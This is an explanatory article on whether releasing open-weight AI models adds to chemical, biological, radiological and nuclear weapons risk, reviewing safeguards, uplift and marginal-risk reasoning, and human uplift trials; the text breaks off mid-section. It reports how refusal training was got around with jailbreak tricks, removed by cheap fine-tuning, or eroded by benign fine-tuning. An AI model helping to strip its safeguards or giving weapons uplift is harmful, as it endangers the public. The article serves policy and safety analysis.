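# Open-weight AI models and the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

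## What open weights are and why they raise a weapons question

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known examples. OpenAI released two in August 2025 under the name gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through a service, where the developer can filter, log and stop what they do. Since about 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether publishing the weights of a capable model makes it easier to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Much of that argument depends on how these models work.

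### Weights and what a download permits

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, until the network produces useful output. The result is a very large file of numbers that contains whatever the model has learned from its training data, harmless or not.

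According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs little, and anyone who downloads them can run the system offline, study it, alter it and pass it on, although the largest models still need serious hardware and skill to run. The developer cannot take a release back. Hosting sites can remove a model, which will stop many casual users, but copies already on other people's machines stay there. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Beijing developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

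People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition of the term is widely used, requires a developer to publish the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the result. Llama fails several of these requirements, since Meta restricts its licence and keeps its training code private. The distinction matters less for the weapons question, because a person who wants to change what a model does needs the weights but can manage without the original data.

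Openness has benefits, and the final premise of the argument below depends on them. Researchers can examine a published model directly instead of sending questions to a company's server. Hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own computers. Developers with little money can adapt a model to a minority language that no large company would support. Openness also lets more companies compete with the few rich firms.

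### How a model learns, and where its safeguards sit

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way. If the data included virology papers, the base model will have learned some virology.

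Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. A developer might train a general model on many radiological images to make it better at reading scans, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Fine-tuning changes the same numbers that pretraining set, but needs far less computing power. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, generated with a stronger model. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model for any purpose. Some closed services also sell fine-tuning, but their developers can screen the data that customers send.

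Developers use fine-tuning to install model-level safeguards, which are refusals trained into the weights. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company trained ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and operate a computer, to refuse every request for help with biological weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable assistance on sensitive biology topics that also have legitimate uses. Refusal training changes a model's behaviour but does not remove knowledge from its weights. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, describes the training as a thin layer on top of that knowledge.

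System-level safeguards are software and staff that the developer runs around a model, and they are not part of its weights. OpenAI uses two automated checks for ChatGPT Agent. A fast classifier checks all of the product's traffic for conversations about biology and passes those to a slower reasoning model, which determines what category of biological content the reply belongs to and whether the user may see it. OpenAI also uses further automated scans and human reviewers, bans users who try to make a biological threat, and may notify the police in extreme cases. Anthropic built a similar system for Claude Opus 4, with classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of CBRN material.

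Suppose a teacher asks ChatGPT Agent, a closed service, how a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. The question goes to the company's servers, where the classifier marks it as biology. The model writes an answer, and the monitor identifies it as a general scientific explanation and lets it through. The teacher sees none of these checks. The company can review the conversation later and cut off the account's access.

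Now the teacher puts the same question to a downloaded model on a laptop with the wireless switched off. The software runs the words through the weights and prints an answer, probably much the same one. No classifier has read the question and no company knows that anyone asked it. The trained refusals did come along with the file, but a question about vaccines gives them nothing to do. If they got in the way of some later question, the teacher could train them out, or look for a copy from which somebody else had already removed them. They may even weaken by accident: Tse and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, benign data eroded a model's safety training. (A firm that hosts an open-weight model for its own customers can add filters and logs. What it cannot do is impose them on everyone else who has the file.)

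Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* lists more than 100 controls against theft of the company's closed model weights. They include limits on how fast data can leave its secure systems, which make it hard to smuggle out so large a file unnoticed. Anthropic guards the weights because a thief could use the model without the deployment protections. Anyone who downloads open weights can also use the model without such protections.

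Once people download a model's weights, its developer can no longer see or control how they use it. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. The company had blocked the conversations (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). If the scientists had used downloaded copies of a model, no developer could have detected their conversations.

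### Four kinds of weapon

CBRN covers four very different kinds of weapon. Chemical weapons poison people. Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms, or the toxins that organisms make. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons get their energy from splitting or fusing atoms.

An attacker faces different obstacles with each type of weapon. The main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is fissile material, which takes an industrial programme to produce and which states guard closely, so even perfect instructions would leave most people no nearer to a bomb. A radiological attack requires much less engineering, but the attacker still has to obtain a radioactive source. Chemical agents require controlled ingredients and a chemist's skill, and they have to be made in quantity. Quantity is less of a barrier in biology because organisms multiply,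 so knowledge and practised laboratory technique matter more. This is one reason the debate about AI has centred on biology. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in *Public Safety*, a chapter of its July 2024 report on open weights, asked future analysts to treat the four risks separately, but they mostly have not. Biology has received most of the testing and chemistry much less, and a finding about one risk does not necessarily apply to the others.

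Biology is hard to police because so much of it is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both legitimate work and harm. OpenAI's categories for ChatGPT Agent range from help that has hardly any legitimate use to textbook explanation. Practical assistance with designing, modifying or growing self-replicating agents falls between the two, because vaccine researchers need it and an attacker would want it too. OpenAI withholds such detail from the general public and has planned a separate programme for vetted scientists, but someone who publishes a model's weights cannot sort users in this way.

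### From a classroom exercise to precautionary safeguards

A one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology contributed a lot to public worry about language models and weapons. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise. Participants without scientific training split into three groups of three or four and asked chatbots, including GPT-4 and some open models, to help them work out how a non-expert might cause a pandemic. Within the hour, the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens, pointed to published laboratory methods, and discussed how someone without the skills might obtain materials and expert help. Two groups met occasional refusals, which they got past with tricks already circulating online, and the third met none.

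Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them. That is a large conclusion to draw from what they called a qualitative classroom exercise, without pre-registration, repeated prompts or detailed records. They also granted that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four candidate agents was especially likely to cause one if someone released it deliberately. Every group used a chatbot, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so the exercise could not measure how much the models added. No one did any laboratory work. The exercise did show that the refusal training of 2023 was easy to get around.

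Official opinion a year later was calmer. In its 2024 chapter NTIA judged that no current model, open or closed, gave any uplift on CBRN tasks over what the internet already offered, though it thought future models might. (Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it.)

By 2025 the leading developers were no longer willing to rule out that their own models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the standard is meant to make the company's models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to protect their weights from theft. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned that the company expected upcoming models to reach the level it calls "High", at which a model could meaningfully help novices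 with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached that level.

Both companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their models were dangerous. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of the capability, and Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the new protections. The commentary *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* observed that OpenAI's safeguards had become "load-bearing" for the first time, meaning that the company's case for safety now depended on them and not just on the model's lack of dangerous abilities. A developer of open weights can hardly make that kind of case, because the safeguards either stay on the developer's server or come with the model in a form the recipient can remove. When OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, it based its case on the model's abilities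 instead. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that, before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harm to see how dangerous it could become.

### The argument in six premises

Writers who think open release adds to the risk of CBRN weapons seldom set out their whole argument in one place. It can be put like this:

1. A capable model helps people with weapons-related work more than a search engine does.
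2. That help relieves a constraint that really stops attackers.
3. Closed models withhold the help, and open release does not.
4. Fine-tuning makes an open model willing to give the help, and perhaps more able to, and nothing built into the weights prevents this.
5. The help is not already available from other sources.
6. The added harm outweighs the benefits of openness.

Premise 1 is a claim about uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) gives the usual reasons for it: a model can combine many sources, explain a topic at a beginner's level, and mention things the user did not know to ask about. The paper left open whether the models available at the time taught better than search engines.

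The argument needs premise 2 because good advice does little for someone who is held back by something else. NTIA noted that information about design may not be the highest barrier, since someone still needs equipment and expertise to physically produce the agent. Anyone making the argument therefore has to say which obstacle a model lowers and for whom, because a novice and a trained microbiologist face different obstacles.

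The comparison between open and closed models depends on premises 3 and 4. Both require closed models' safeguards to work reasonably well, since a closed model that anyone can talk into answering withholds very little. Premise 4 also combines two separate claims, that a model's refusals can be removed and that the model can be made more capable. NTIA cites a 2023 result in which removing the refusals from one Llama 2 model cost less than $200. Making a model more capable means training it to do something it could not do before, which is a different and possibly much harder job. If the weights never contained the dangerous knowledge, removing refusals alone achieves little.

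Premise 5 concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and literature already allow. Whether the premise is true can change from month to month, because each open release becomes one of the "other sources" that people compare the next release with.

If premises 1 to 5 hold for some model and some weapon, then publishing that model's weights adds to the risk of that weapon. The conclusion that the developer should keep the weights private also requires premise 6. A person could accept the first five premises and still favour publication because the added risk is small and the benefits to science, privacy and competition are large. Someone who gives each premise only moderate odds may still think the combined probability is high enough to worry about, given how many people a successful biological attack could kill.

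## Uplift and marginal risk: two different comparisons

Premise 1 of the argument is a claim about uplift, which compares people who have a model with people who do not. Premise 5 is a claim about marginal risk, which compares the world after a release with the world as it would have been without it. Writers often confuse the two, and studies of marginal risk are even called "uplift studies", according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The distinction matters because a model can give its users a great deal of uplift while its release adds almost nothing to the risk.

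### How to state uplift

To measure uplift, researchers usually set two groups the same task and let both use their ordinary resources, but give only one group a model. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ is the rate without it, uplift is either the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀.

Whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference can change which group appears to gain more. In a hypothetical example, a model raises novices' chance of completing a task from 1% to 2%, and trained biologists' chance from 40% to 50%. The novices gain more by ratio, since their chance doubles while the biologists' rises by a quarter, but the biologists gain more by difference, at ten percentage points compared with one. If 1,000 people in each group tried, the model would produce 10 extra successes among the novices and 100 among the biologists.

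Harm depends on the number of extra successes, so the difference is the better measure of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people. The size of each group also matters. If 1,000 novices try for every 50 biologists, the novices' one-percentage-point gain yields 10 extra successes, while the biologists' ten-point gain yields only 5.

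Some researchers report an odds ratio instead, which readers easily mistake for a ratio of success rates. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. That ratio alone doesn't show how many more people succeeded, because the increase also depends on the success rate without the model. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises a 1% chance of success to about 4.5%, and a 40% chance to about 76%.

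### When a useful model adds no risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow. This is R₁ − R₀, where R₁ is the total risk with the release and R₀ is the total risk without it.

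Suppose novices succeed at some harmful task 1% of the time with a search engine and 3% of the time with a new open-weight model. The new model's uplift over search is two percentage points, which triples the success rate. But if attackers can already download an older model that also gives a 3% success rate, the marginal risk of publishing the new one is close to zero, even though its uplift over search is unchanged.

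The marginal risk of releasing a model that only matches an older one is zero only if attackers would otherwise have used the older one. For that to hold, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, attackers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know which model would help them most, and they note that an open model may demand more computing power or skill than some attackers have. They also think two models would probably sometimes be more useful than one, since different models have different strengths. A release by a famous company might therefore add some risk even if an obscure rival had published an equally capable model a month before.

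An equally capable closed model, by contrast, gives the same help only to people who get past its safeguards, so releasing its weights could add a good deal of risk even though its abilities are not new. Kapoor and colleagues still caution against assuming that closed releases are safer, and want analysts to examine how often closed models' safeguards fail.

### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula connects the two comparisons:

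extra expected harm = N × s × (p₁ − p₀) × D

N is the number of attempts in a given period, and s is the share of attackers who use the model. As before, p₁ and p₀ are the chances of success with the model and without it. D is the average harm from a successful attack.

Suppose there are 20 attempts in a decade, half the attackers use the model, it raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. (These figures only illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.) The model would then cause an average of 20 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 10,000, or 2,000, extra deaths per decade. That average comes from 0.2 extra successful attacks per decade, so roughly four decades in five would pass without one, and such a decade would be weak evidence that the model was harmless.

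The estimate of 2,000 deaths comes from comparing the model with search engines. For the marginal risk of publishing the model, p₀ has to be attackers' chance of success with whatever they would have used instead. If they already had an open model that gave them a 2.5% chance, the gain shrinks to half a percentage point and the estimate to 500 deaths, and both fall to zero if they already had an equally capable model.

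The formula also treats N as fixed, which may be wrong. With a helpful model, some people might attempt an attack who would otherwise have dropped the idea. Four such people per decade, each with a 3% chance of success, would add 0.12 expected successful attacks, or 1,200 expected deaths, to the original 2,000.

The change in the chance of success is the only term researchers can test by experiment, and even then they have to use safe stand-ins for the real task. There is little history from which to estimate N, because serious attempts are rare and those who make them hide them. Nobody can observe s for a model that runs on private machines. D is even harder to estimate, because a successful attack might kill a handful of people or start a pandemic, so the average depends almost entirely on the rare worst cases. Raising D from 10,000 to 10 million raises the estimate from 2,000 deaths to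 2 million for the same model.

Some researchers have tried to estimate the risk numerically anyway. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without language models, from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then adding the effect of the model. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report by Luca Righetti, uses similar sources to turn capability test results into estimates of the risk of an attack. Making such estimates requires people to write down assumptions that they would otherwise leave vague, but it cannot make up for the missing historical data.

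Much of the appeal of marginal risk is that, as Williams and colleagues observe, it is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, the total amount. In the formula, the model's advantage over search was four times its advantage over the older open model (2,000 deaths against 500), and that ratio would be the same for any values of N, s and D, provided they did not differ between the two comparisons. But comparing models this way does not establish whether the smaller advantage amounts to 500 deaths or five.

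### Whose uplift, and at what stage

A model may help with some stages of a weapons project far more than others. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, recommend separate measurements for information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Gathering information means finding and understanding what others have published. Planning means turning that information into an ordered set of steps, and troubleshooting means working out why a step went wrong. Physical execution means carrying out the steps with real equipment and materials.

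In another invented example, which leaves out troubleshooting, a novice has a 20% chance of finding the necessary information, a 25% chance of turning it into a workable plan, and a 2% chance of carrying out the plan in a laboratory. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.02, or 0.1%. If a model raises the first chance to 80% and the second to 50% but doesn't help with laboratory work, the overall chance becomes 0.8%. A researcher who tested only information would report a fourfold gain, one who tested only planning would report a doubling, and one who ran a laboratory trial would report no effect. Each would be right about the step they tested, but none would have measured the overall gain, which is eightfold, or 0.7 percentage points.

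A model that helped only with the desk-based stages could never raise this novice's overall chance of success above 2%, the chance of succeeding at the laboratory work. If the model also doubled that chance to 4%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 1.6%, a bigger increase than the improvements in information and planning produced together.

Real results differ in the same way. Chan and colleagues report that novices with models were about four times as accurate as an internet-only group on a set of computer-based tasks, and that a separate trial found no significant gain in completing laboratory tasks. The first study measured accuracy on a set of questions, while the second measured the share of people who finished an experiment, and the participants and models also differed. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies.

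The attacker matters as much as the stage. CSIS pictures each attacker on a partly built ladder whose rungs are things like skill, money, equipment and materials. A model adds some of the missing rungs, and the same additions can take one attacker to the top but leave another far from it.

A lone novice mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, but still lacks hands-on skill. A person with some university training in biology may gain more than the novice, according to Chan and colleagues, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Specialists working in their own field mostly gain speed and breadth. An organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment to turn advice into work that no member could do alone. Someone inside a legitimate laboratory may already have passed the checks that would stop an outsider.

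States already have so much expertise that their relative gain from AI models is probably small. But Chan and colleagues point out that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state adds it to specialist staff and advanced facilities. A trial on novices that is reassuring about lone attackers may therefore not be reassuring about governments.

### The framework of Kapoor and colleagues

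By early 2024 people were making confident claims about the dangers of open models with very different comparisons in mind, or with none. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for any analysis of misuse, which they adapted from threat modelling, a method that computer-security engineers use to think through attacks:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry it out.
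2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk, considering those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then assessed seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Their example for biosecurity was a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues on whether releasing the weights of future models would give many people access to pandemic agents. Kapoor and colleagues found that the paper described the threat clearly and the existing defences partly, but did not address how a lone attacker might proceed without a model. It also made no comparison with what is on the internet and gave no evidence that the safeguards of closed models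 would hold.

Those are serious gaps for a paper about the effect of releasing weights, but they do not show that the effect is small. Kapoor and colleagues write that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, only that it does not demonstrate an increase in risk on its own. The framework does not settle whether restricting a release requires proof of danger or publishing requires proof of safety, so readers will take the same gaps as a reason to publish or to wait, depending on which proof they want first.

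The framework does not always favour openness either. Kapoor and colleagues applied it themselves and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, at least as of 2024. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce and plausible defences were hard to find. They also admit that the framework cannot be used to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

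### Compared with what?

Steps 2 and 3 describe a world without open models, while Step 4 allows a comparison with the status quo, which already includes a great many. Developers are also inconsistent in the baselines they use, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes a standard fixed in the past from an assessment of marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* offers clearer names. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it moves each time a more dangerous one is released.

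Excerpts from company policies that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025 show that companies use different baselines. Amazon counted uplift beyond public research or existing tools, and gave internet search as its example. Microsoft's list of existing tools included "currently available open-weights models". If attackers' success rate is 1% with a search engine, 2.5% with an existing open model and 3% with a new model, the new model adds two percentage points compared with the search engine but half a point by Microsoft's standard. Meta counted a model as critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading, no model could meet that test once two equally capable ones were available.

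A developer that uses current AI as its baseline must still decide whether to include its own earlier models or only its competitors'. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also raises the question of whether to include models that competitors are expected to release soon. If every company included them, each could justify behaving recklessly because it expected the others to do the same.

### How small steps add up

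Suppose a developer publishes a model only if it raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than one percentage point over the best model already available. If the chance starts at 1% and each release adds 0.8 points, every release meets this rule, but after ten releases the chance is 9%.

This is the main objection to judging each release against the last, and it appears in both editions of the international safety report. The 2025 edition compares the problem to a frog failing to notice the water heating up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with other models can be useful, but calls it "bad risk management policy" to make open-weight releases depend on a comparison with the previous one. The objection is stronger for open weights because the developer of a closed model can lower the baseline by tightening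 the model's safeguards or withdrawing it, while the baseline set by open models can only stay the same or rise.

A related worry is that marginal reasoning can excuse everyone at once. In the discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another disagreed, giving the example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is 99.2%, and with one developer removed it is still 96%. Each can therefore truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points, some thirty times less than the total, which supports the second participant. Williams and colleagues give a legal parallel, in which a worker spends time at five companies' asbestos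 mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every one of them liable.

Open releases may also affect the safeguards on closed models. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's policy had a similar clause with more conditions, including that the company publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer. A capable open model with removable refusals is an obvious candidate to trigger such clauses. Williams and colleagues fear a race to the bottom in which the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

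Supporters of the marginal approach have a good answer to part of this. A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot undo earlier releases. If an equal model is already available, withholding another denies people its benefits and protects almost nobody, even if the earlier releases were unwise. Risk also does not necessarily grow with each release. An open model weaker than the best existing one adds little, and defences can improve in the meantime, which is why Kapoor and colleagues made defences a separate step. Tse and colleagues add that open models can also help defenders, though net risk falls only if defences improve faster than capabilities reach attackers.

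None of that helps anyone notice that the chance of success has gone from 1% to 9%, but a fixed baseline does. Measured against the technology of 2023, the second release in the example already brings the total rise to 1.6 points, which breaks the one-point rule. But every later model breaks the rule too, including one that only equals a model anybody can already download, so a developer that followed the rule strictly would withhold models for no benefit.

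It makes sense to report both figures, which for the tenth release are 0.8 points over the previous model and 8 points over 2023. The developer needs the first to know what withholding the model would achieve, while a government deciding how much to spend on defences, or whether to restrict releases in general, needs the second. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers at least to state which kind of baseline they use, and to prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release. With open weights, such a review can stop the eleventh release but cannot take back the first ten, so developers would have to act well before the total risk became unacceptable.

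## Language models against search engines on written tasks

Most tests of premise 1, that a capable model helps people with weapons-related work more than a search engine does, have used written tasks. Participants answer technical questions or write a plan, some using a model and the internet, others the internet alone. Trials in 2023 and 2024 found at most a small advantage from using a model. More recent trials have found large gains on hard biology questions, but the largest trial so far found no clear gain on complete plans for a biological attack.

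### What a model adds to a search engine

A search engine returns a list of pages that match the user's words, and those pages can help a lot. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips for making biological threats could already be found with a quick search, and that participants found them more easily than the company expected. But the user still has to know what to search for, pick out the reliable pages, understand them, and notice when they disagree.

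A model can select and combine relevant material for the user and answer follow-up questions. A user can also paste in a draft and ask what is wrong with it, which isn't possible with a traditional search engine.

However, a model can invent a fact and state it as confidently as a true one. OpenAI noticed that one version of its GPT-4 model sometimes cited sources that did not exist. Web pages are often wrong too, but a reader can see who published them. A novice who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one may therefore lose some of the time a model saves, either by checking everything or by acting on a mistake.

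### The first trials

The research institute RAND tested two chatbots from the summer of 2023 (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played the part of groups planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, while two teams also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

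Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined each plan's biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan that scored 9 for operations and 1 for biology would get 3 overall, instead of the 5 it would get from an ordinary average.

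Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The difference of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, which means that a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 64% of the time if the chatbots made no difference. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

With only four teams in the internet-only group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The published figures imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. These chatbots therefore probably could not have turned a typical plan into a satisfactory one, but they may have helped somewhat.

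Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. RAND added three teams to one scenario, all with chatbots. Two of them, whose members had little experience of biology or language models, scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third consisted of people skilled at jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its refusals with cleverly worded prompts. It scored 5.24, the highest of all, yet Mouton and colleagues credit this mainly to the team's careful reading of academic papers. (The score may also be flattering, since this plan skipped a discussion among the judges that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.)

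OpenAI ran a larger trial, with 50 biology experts and 50 students, and published it in January 2024. The experts had PhDs and laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone did five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Each task involved a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn how to make any one of them from start to finish.

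On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. GPT-4 saved neither group any time. None of the gains was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI made about 50 comparisons across five measures, five tasks and two groups. A few of those would probably look significant by chance even if GPT-4 had no effect, so OpenAI required stronger evidence for each one. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested nothing else.

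OpenAI also pointed out that such corrections are designed to prevent false alarms, while missing a real danger may be the worse mistake in this field. That is a fair point, and "a small gain, uncertain in size" describes the result better than "no effect".

Meta tested Llama 3, an open-weight model, before releasing it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), pairs of participants had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some pairs had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Meta connected Llama 3 to web search, software for running code, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers, whereas the GPT-4 users in OpenAI's trial could not browse the web through the model. Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3 and judged the risk from releasing it to be low.

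Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody should treat the RAND and OpenAI findings as conclusive, given the limits of both trials. The findings also went out of date quickly. A year later, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued that the models of the time were already adding to that risk.

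### Large gains on hard biology questions

The strongest evidence for premise 1 is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the arts and social sciences, answered written and multiple-choice biology questions over two months, sometimes with language models and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computer-based tasks. Most of them did only one task, either with models or without.

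The time limit ranged from an hour and a half for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The others had to use Google search without AI summaries. Ordinary search engines now show these summaries by default, so the comparison is with the pre-AI internet of a few years ago.

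Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points, which makes it roughly three and a half times as high. The interval is for an odds ratio, and 4.16 appears to be one too, since multiplying the odds for a 5% success rate by 4.16 gives a rate of about 18%. The gain is large by any of these measures, although novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

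On a test about working with human pathogens, the novices' score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts with internet access scored 31.0%. On a virology test, the novices went from 5.1% to 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so these results do not show that a novice with a model knows more than a virologist. On a third test, of general molecular biology, the experts scored higher, with 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

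The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, about twice the novices' score. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that novices were not getting the most out of the models. Uplift could therefore grow without any improvement in the models if people learn when to trust them.

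(There was one written test, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the novices scored 27.8% and beat even the best model's 21.1%. It had only 18 questions, however, and some participants had found questions from it posted online.)

Participants most often named explaining concepts as the most useful kind of help, followed by finding information. Only 12% chose spotting errors. But when the researchers used software to analyse the written responses, they found that corrections of major errors were 37 percentage points more common among people with models (with an interval of 6 to 67 points). The size of the difference is very uncertain, but it suggests that users may underrate a model's ability to catch their mistakes.

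Models made no clear difference on the longest task, a virology problem. Novices averaged 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suspect this removed the hardest part, finding the paper. If they are right, much of a model's value on the other tasks came from selecting the right information. The result is shaky, though, because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions.

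The study's main weakness is its small sample. Only ten people answered the written questions, and usually only two worked on each question. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than most novices would. On the other hand, the written-task participants were mostly paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, and a determined attacker would presumably try harder.

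Zhang and colleagues note that novices in Anthropic's own tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 also improved notably on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They criticize earlier uplift trials for having as few as eight to ten participants. In groups that small, one unusually able person can change the average considerably.

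### Complete attack plans

Planning an attack differs from answering a hard question correctly because dozens of answers have to fit together. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested planning on a much larger scale in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, recruited 527 non-experts and divided them among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Those in the biological scenario had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a life sciences degree.

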